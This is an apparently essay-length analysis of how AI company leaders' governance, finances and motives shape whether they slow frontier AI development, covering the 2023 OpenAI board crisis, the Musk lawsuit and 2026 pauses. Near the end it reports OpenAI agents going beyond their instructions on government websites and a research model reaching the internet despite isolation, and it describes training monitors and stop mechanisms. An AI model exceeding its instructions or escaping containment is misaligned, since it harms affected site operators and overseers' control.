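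Public benefit corporations have more freedom. Anthropic is one, and its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law protects any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Amodei could therefore say openly that a delay will cost shareholders money and that he considers it worth it.

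That duty allows the board to be cautious but does little to force it to be. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. Shareholders of a listed company can, if they hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, about 24,000 Anthropic shares would be enough. Even then, a court would defer to the board whether it chose to go faster or to wait.

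A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk founded xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation in 2023, and it had dropped the designation by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. He was suing OpenAI at the time, alleging that it had abandoned its public mission.

### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

Before its restructuring, OpenAI had a non-profit board with complete legal control over a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary had no votes, their profits were capped, and they were advised in writing to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board should have been able to restrain the chief executive if formal power were enough to do so.

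The board had six members. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision moments before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers, including Pachocki, resigned that evening.

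Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. The directors approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, but Amodei declined. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

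Nadella's announcement gave OpenAI's staff the option of moving to Microsoft. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join the new group unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later promised to match their pay. Sutskever also signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

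The employees also had a great deal of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and if most of the staff had left, their shares might have become nearly worthless. It is impossible to say how many signed the letter for the money and how many out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board or pressure from colleagues, though all of these were reasons to support his return.

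By then the directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but they could not have kept the company running without him. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much of their work. Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

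The directors explained themselves only later. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever said that most of the memo's evidence came from Murati.

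OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never published the full report, which makes it hard to reconcile these findings with Toner's complaint about safety processes.

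This episode is weaker evidence that money defeats safety than people often assume, because the directors never asked anyone to slow down and refused to tell their own staff why they had acted. If the board had shown employees evidence of a dangerous model, it might have kept many more of them. Toner and McCauley drew the broader lesson anyway, writing in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

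The crisis is better evidence about who holds power in a company whose value lies mostly in its staff. Employees could use that power against a cautious chief executive as well as for a popular one. If Altman announced a two-year delay tomorrow, his employees could threaten to leave for a faster company, and the directors would remember the last such threat. Much would depend on whether the staff shared his fears. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that a good number of them might.

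### Pressure without a vote

Investors can also influence a company by deciding whether to give it more money. OpenAI's investors had no votes in the non-profit, but they did much to bring about OpenAI's restructuring. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion round, and could cut its own contribution to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

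OpenAI needed the money because it was losing so much. Microsoft's accounts for the third quarter of 2025 implied that OpenAI had lost roughly $10 billion that quarter. In November, Altman said the company had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing infrastructure over eight years. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, according to CNBC. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that some of the commitments were closer to plans than to firm obligations.

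Anthropic's finances are healthier. It made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a loss of about 3 per cent of revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Rijo attributes the reversal to $5 billion of short-term computing, which the company presumably bought to meet demand or train models sooner. Mowshowitz points out that a much larger headline loss of about $80 billion came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss as the shares rose in value.

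The long-term contracts are a bigger constraint. Rijo reports $895.4 billion of computing commitments, more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a figure of $417 billion for future computing and infrastructure leases. Such contracts usually require payment whether or not the customer needs the chips. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers instead of training models, but only if customers keep buying, and they may not if its models fall behind. Signing these contracts therefore makes it more expensive for a leader to slow down later.

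Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion about strategy from the prospectus. In his account, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow down on its own beyond accepting embedded evaluators. Amodei announced the six-week delay five weeks after the filing, so the company's statements to investors left him some room to delay. But a six-week delay is much easier to reconcile with that business plan than a year-long one.

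In July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a message obtained by WIRED that he wanted to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The company had ruled out taking money from Saudi Arabia the year before. Amodei admitted that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money.

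He still opposed building powerful data centres in the Gulf, and he wanted purely financial investors with no control over the company. But he recognised that they could gain influence anyway, because a company finds it harder to refuse investors when it hopes to raise more money from them in the next round. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, helped lead another in February 2026.

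In the memo, Amodei applies the powerlessness claim to money, arguing that Anthropic would fall behind if it refused the Gulf investment its rivals were taking. As with the original claim, the conclusion follows only if the company has to stay at the frontier. Amodei thinks it does, to keep its influence on safety. But nobody was forcing him to take the money, and he did not claim otherwise.

Anthropic's stock market listing has made the company much less dependent on any one investor. Buyers of the shares can sell them to someone else, but they can't ask Anthropic for their money back. Anthropic increased the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million and still sold them above the expected price range (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, and Anthropic sold the rest. The banks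 running the sale then bought another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026), so the company received about $92 billion before fees, close to what Amodei had hoped to raise in the Gulf. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, which together with the listing proceeds would cover about a quarter of Anthropic's computing commitments.

Anthropic now has a public share price. At $83 a share, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That valuation makes sense only if the company keeps growing fast, and growth had already slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A long delay could bring the price down sharply. Shareholders could not dismiss Amodei for that, but his employees' shares would lose value, and rivals could offer those employees more.

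Altman has chosen to wait before taking OpenAI public. In June, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its own S-1 but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September he called this an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay. His view that a private company can do safety work better is plausible for one that covers its own costs, since it has no public share price to fall when it delays a product. But a private company that needs tens of billions of dollars a year has to keep persuading a small number of very large investors, who can ask for terms like SoftBank's.

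### Which leaders investors can stop

Musk is the least able to claim that investors constrain him. He says he agrees with Amodei about pacing, and he controls SpaceX's votes through a structure he designed, which would keep him in charge through almost any dispute with shareholders. Zuckerberg is just as secure but has never wanted to slow down, so the question of whether investors would stop him hasn't come up. Their security makes everyone else less secure, because no director or shareholder can overrule either man if he is wrong about AI.

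Amodei and his co-founders have also protected themselves from public shareholders. He needs the support of at least three of the other six co-founders to use the group's votes, and he needs the directors elected by the trust not to turn against him. Neither group seems likely to punish caution, since most of their members joined an organisation that presents caution as its purpose. His real constraints are the staff and the computing contracts he agreed to himself.

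Pichai could lose his job if Page and Brin disliked a slowdown, and Hassabis could not order one for Alphabet. Altman's position is less clear. He has no controlling votes, he depends on outside capital, and a board can dismiss him. But that board must ignore investors' interests when it decides about safety, and the last board to dismiss him lasted only five days after doing so. If he asked for a delay of a few months, citing safety, OpenAI's investors could not vote on it and could only threaten to withhold money in the next funding round.

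## Status, self-image and the sincerity of the warnings

Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI, so he probably does not run it mainly for the money. Founders can also want to be the person who builds the technology, or believe that they are the safest person to build it. Both motives are status incentives, and in the assurance game they are part of b, the private reward for racing. A leader can feel them even when no investor is pressing him.

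Running a leading AI company makes a founder rich and famous, and he may believe it also lets him make AI safer. His conduct is therefore usually just as consistent with wanting money or status as with sincerely wanting to reduce the risk. These motives lead to different behaviour mainly when a careful rival pulls ahead. A founder who cares most about money will step aside if somebody pays him enough. One who cares most about the risk will help or join the rival and won't mind who gets the credit. One who cares most about status will keep competing and find reasons to distrust the rival.

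In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first, which is what someone who cared most about the risk would do. No frontier company has yet stopped competing in favour of another.

### "Someone other than Google"

Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. They argued at a party about whether machines would replace humanity, and Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans, according to The New York Times. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the leading AI laboratory came to belong to a company whose co-founder, Page, did not mind the outcome Musk feared most.

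Emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show how he and Altman responded. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, which Oliver Habryka compiled in 2024, opens with Altman's May 2015 message about developing AI before Google did. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give its technology to the world through a non-profit. A month later he suggested that a board of five, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the right use wasn't obvious.

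The founders did think about safety. Altman promised to support regulation "aggressively", and he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. But in June 2015 he proposed holding back an open letter he was planning about regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. Waiting was a reasonable tactic because Altman expected more people to support the letter by then, but it delayed the public warning.

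In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails warned Musk that giving AI away could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The following month he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped".

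By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and wanted to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman told him they were worried that he would end up with absolute control of the most powerful AI. They wrote that he had said he hated being a chief executive, yet he wanted the title so that "everyone will know that you are the one who is in charge". Musk feared that Hassabis might become a dictator, and they thought it made no sense to respond by creating a company that would let Musk become one.

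In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

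In Musk's defence, he had written a week earlier that his initial control would "change quickly", and that his influence would fall to 25 per cent once the board had sixteen members. An investor who supplies most of the money often wants control at the start. Still, the people in the exchange were arguing about which of them should be in charge of AI, and none of them doubted that it was dangerous.

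### Brockman's diary and the verdict

Musk's lawyers obtained Greg Brockman's diary. In an entry from 2017, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He testified before the trial that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reports. By the trial, his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion.

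Brockman's entry for 6 November 2017 is more about rivalry than money. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", meaning Musk. Musk had told him that nobody would give a non-profit the billions it needed, and Brockman looked forward to proving that he and his colleagues could outperform Musk at something Musk was great at. That ambition has nothing to do with making AI safe, although he could easily have wanted both.

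Musk's lawyers also quoted Brockman's line that it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the entry and argues that Brockman was explaining why he would not accept Musk's terms and then break them. The longer text partly supports this, because Brockman was describing something he thought would be wrong. But he also wrote that Musk would be able to say "correctly" that they had not been honest with him in the end. OpenAI's other allegations, including that Musk talked about his children controlling advanced AI, are one side's account of a private negotiation.

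Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so the court never decided whether the founders had broken a promise, and the emails and diary are better evidence about the founders than the verdict is.

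### The founding of Anthropic and xAI

Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control human-level AI, however good that person's intentions. Amodei came to distrust OpenAI's leaders for a different reason. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) retells a *New Yorker* story about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. To avert an arms race, Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. By his account, Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win.

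Alexander, a sympathetic narrator, describes Amodei as the leader of a safety faction that usually lost such arguments. But Amodei also helped speed up the race. He led much of the work that scaled up OpenAI's language models, including GPT-3, then left with his colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021 so that a company they trusted would also be at the frontier.

Umoh applies the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice" to people in this position, who can leave an institution that is going wrong or stay and try to change it. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and built a competitor. That gave them more control over how one company behaved, but OpenAI continued without them.

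On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to it quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

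Musk had registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the letter came out. He announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. At the launch he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

The six-month pause that Elon Musk called for in the letter would have done little to hinder his own plans. xAI had no model anywhere near GPT-4, so the pause would have held back OpenAI while he hired staff and bought chips. This doesn't prove that he signed for that reason, since he had been warning about AI for nearly nine years. But he could have shown that he meant it by promising that xAI would not develop competing models for as long as he was asking others to stop.

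### More rivals or better habits

OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, but they made Google speed up its AI work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", rushed out a chatbot and merged their two main AI laboratories. Satya Nadella, whose company had financed OpenAI, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Anthropic and xAI then joined the race, and in 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and founded another company, Safe Superintelligence.

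The founders reply that a careful newcomer improves everyone's habits. Anthropic has the best claim to this, because its rivals wrote safety policies like its own. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes Amodei as saying that other companies have also adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to judge and revise its own answers by a written set of principles. The method makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so rivals gave up nothing by copying it. xAI's record is much weaker. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it did not at first publish the kind of safety report that its main competitors usually do.

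The same company can both improve norms and speed up progress, and nobody has a good way to work out the net effect.

### The case for sincerity

On 27 October 2013 Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, discussed AI risk with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worried about superhuman AI for years. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* opens with Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, saying that he, Amodei and another friend often complained about MIRI's strategy. So Amodei was arguing about how to prevent an AI catastrophe before he worked in the industry or had a product to sell.

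Alexander also cites a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, by then working at OpenAI, worried about an arms race and hoped that AI companies could cooperate. He proposed something similar in 2026. Altman's early warning is weaker evidence of sincerity. He published his blog post in February 2015, three months before he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk, and he may already have had one in mind.

Many people with much less to gain share the fear. Alexander describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Most of them were academics. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

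Alexander concludes that the stories about marketing and regulatory capture are "clearly false". His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the warnings did not begin as a corporate plot and that an intelligent person can believe them without owning shares. Someone who formed a sincere belief in 2013 can still find it commercially useful in 2026.

### The case for marketing and capture

Warning people that a product might be powerful enough to destroy humanity also suggests that it can handle ordinary work such as accounting. An early example came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because of possible misuse. The decision drew enormous attention to the model, and OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

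Critics made the same complaint about the warnings of 2026. Quartz allowed that Amodei's January essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated Claude on the same day. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic updates its products constantly. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) makes a better case, noting that both companies wanted public favour and new capital before listing their shares. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in the article that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Anthropic responded that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

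Anthropic probably included the warnings in its prospectus for legal protection, rather than to advertise or confess. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents because investors can sue over risks the company failed to mention.

In October 2025, Sacks made the regulatory version of the charge, writing that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, and Amodei published a rebuttal (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

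California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That leaves out nearly every start-up, which weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals. The charge is stronger against Altman's 2023 proposal to license powerful models, because a company that already has lawyers and a safety team can get a licence more easily than a newcomer can.

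Karpf believes Amodei means what he says, but thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt tests and audits it already uses. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, he says, so an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. Equal pay would not solve the problem if the money came from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Karpf is right that this is a weakness in the plan, but public funding and a ban on evaluators joining the companies they assess could reduce it.

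A rule can be good even if it benefits the person proposing it. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers supported the same laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws removed their legal competition. Andreessen used the comparison in his 2023 essay, casting chief executives who want AI regulation as the bootleggers. But one person can have both motives, and if Amodei does, the only way to judge his proposals is by what they would do.

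### A real belief with a convenient conclusion

In motivated reasoning, people sincerely believe a conclusion that they reached partly because they wanted it to be true. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) found that people cannot believe whatever they like. They need arguments that would persuade a reasonable observer, so they search harder for arguments that support the conclusion they want. A leader may be right that AI is dangerous, and bias may affect only his further conclusion that he should therefore build it.

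The best evidence for this reading is that founders kept concluding they should run a leading laboratory themselves, even as the people they distrusted changed. OpenAI's founders distrusted the people at Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted those at OpenAI, and Musk in 2023 distrusted both. China later became another concern. One reader of the email archive predicts that people like Musk will seldom seriously consider joining somebody else's project to improve it, and the emails from 2015 contain no sign that Musk or Altman seriously considered doing so.

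The leaders of frontier companies would all be people who had concluded that building AI was right, even if nobody had reasoned badly, because the many people who feared AI and decided not to build it do not run these companies. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research non-profit.

Research on overconfidence makes it likely that bias plays some part in founders' belief that they are the safest people to build AI. A review by Ethan Zell and colleagues (2020), covering more than 950,000 people, confirmed that most people rate themselves above average, and more so for character than for ability. Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay (2017) found that almost everyone in their study overrated their own moral qualities. Founders seem to be at least as prone to this. When Arnold Cooper and colleagues (1988) surveyed 2,994 new business owners, 81 per cent gave themselves at least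 a 70 per cent chance of success, but only 39 per cent thought a similar business had such good odds. Founders' confidence that they are the safest people to build AI is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

According to moral licensing, another popular theory, giving a warning would make leaders feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) found that the evidence for this effect was much weaker after they corrected for unpublished studies that found nothing, so the theory is a poor basis for judging anyone.

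### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it does not bind them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want similar things, but less so as their interests diverge.

In the assurance game in the earlier tables, company A gets 4 or 3 if company B slows down and only 1 or 2 if B races. A wants B to slow down whatever A itself plans to do, so it would promise "We will slow down if you do" whether or not it meant to keep its word. Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. The four leaders' agreement on 12 September therefore gave each of them little reason to trust the others.

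An action is better evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would find it too expensive. Suppose that being believed is worth $2 billion to a company, in goodwill, recruits and lighter treatment by governments, and that a sincere leader also values the safety gained by a delay at $3 billion. If the delay costs $1 billion, both a sincere leader and a cynical one will choose it, so nobody learns which kind of leader the company has. If it costs $4 billion, only the sincere leader will choose it. If it costs $6 billion, neither will. Michael Spence set out this logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), with education as the signal.

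A simple test follows from this: would the speaker lose money, rank or control if he acted on what he says?

| Statement | Money | Rank among companies | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 statement that extinction risk should be a global priority | Nothing, since it names no action | Nothing | Nothing |
| Musk's support for a six-month pause in 2023 | Very little | He would probably gain | Nothing |
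| Amodei's proposed legal wait before companies use new models for AI research | Some | Little, since rivals must wait too | Some, to the government |
| Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible | Nearly everything | Everything | Much of his influence over AI |
| OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival that is ahead | A great deal | Everything | Most of it |

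The leaders' most expensive promises depend on conditions they judge themselves. Amodei decides whether safe AI still seems possible, and OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough. Their more immediate proposals, such as a law that binds everyone, would cost money but let the leading company keep its lead.

Some of their former employees have gone further. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he thought this could cost him about $2 million in shares. He didn't know then that OpenAI would later drop its threat to take departing employees' equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic. Amodei also took a risk when he left a senior job at OpenAI, though he gained control of a company that has since made him one of the richest people in the field.

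If a leader accepts a delay, that is fairly good evidence that his warnings are sincere, but refusing one proves little. A leader who honestly believes the world is safer with his company in front will think a delay makes things worse, and he will refuse one that a cynic might accept for the publicity.

Nobody outside the AI companies can know how much of a leader's conduct comes from fear, money, status or self-deception, and the leader may not know either. Musk's lawsuit exposed OpenAI's early emails and Brockman's diary, and each side's lawyers chose the passages that helped them. No court has published a comparable record from inside Anthropic or xAI. If Amodei seems to have purer motives than Brockman, this difference in evidence may be part of the reason.

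## What leaders have done without waiting for others

OpenAI stopped training some of its most advanced models twice between July and October 2026, although no rival had agreed to stop too and no law required it. Anthropic has held back one model and delayed another. Neither company has lost its place at the frontier so far, which suggests that slowing down without rivals is less damaging than the leaders say. But the steps were short, and most of them followed an accident.

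### OpenAI's pauses

In the first pause, a small one, OpenAI suspended access to a model that could work on a single task for a very long time. Some of its staff had been trying out the model in July, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI wrote new tests in response.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much larger pause, prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. The company first halted research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time as engineers secured them. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on 18 August.

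OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the pause but gives no figure. It says the automated monitors that now check its most capable models as they train and use tools need roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they check. A job that occupies 1,000 chips therefore needs about 200 more, which a rival that skips the monitoring can use for something else.

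The pause was only partly voluntary. Altman said the breach had forced it, Axios reported. OpenAI's own rules also gave it a reason to pause. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, and on 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's staff were another source of pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four senior people in safety and ethics who had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave without a pause. Leaders usually say they would lose talent if they slowed down, but OpenAI might have lost more that summer by carrying on.

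As the powerlessness claim predicts, Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that it did not need one as long as it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. But OpenAI lost very little of its position, perhaps because the two-week pause did not slow it much. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Five days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Curi and colleagues reported.

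The second pause became public after OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Within hours, the company announced that it had paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September, when a research model had gained limited access to the internet, to 1 October. If those dates are right, OpenAI paused training five days before the public heard about the websites, so bad publicity explains the announcement better than the pause itself.

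There is no public sign that any rival paused with OpenAI in September. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks that autumn, but for its own reasons.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a fixed period. By her test, the pause was too short. It was meant partly to isolate research models from the internet, but about a month later one of them reached it.

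OpenAI has since made its rules stricter. Its frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an "aspirational north star".

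A review restrains a chief executive only if he can't overrule it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees those leaders. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. Under these rules, Altman and his colleagues could pause without anyone's permission and decide when to resume.

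### Models held back from the public

Withholding a finished model is easier to verify than pausing training, because customers know whether they can use the model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company decided not to offer the model to the public and instead gave access to around fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first. It also offered up to $100 million of free use.

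No government had ordered this. A week later OpenAI offered its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted defenders. OpenAI already had a programme for such users, so it may not have been copying Anthropic. Still, it did not take advantage of Anthropic's caution by selling its model to everyone, which could have won it customers.

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August for a similar reason. By 1 September it had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. OpenAI released it anyway on 3 September, but at first limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, a plan reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The delay,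 counted from 7 August, was less than four weeks.

OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for longer. It held the model back on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence in an agent, so OpenAI was giving up something valuable. But it also announced the delay the day before the White House lunch, when it was useful to look careful. By late November customers were using a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

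These delays probably cost less money than they appear to. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a product, and pausing a training run may even free some chips to serve them.

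Holding back a model keeps criminals from using it, but the company can still use it to build the next one.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic used to publish what its models discovered about cryptography. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

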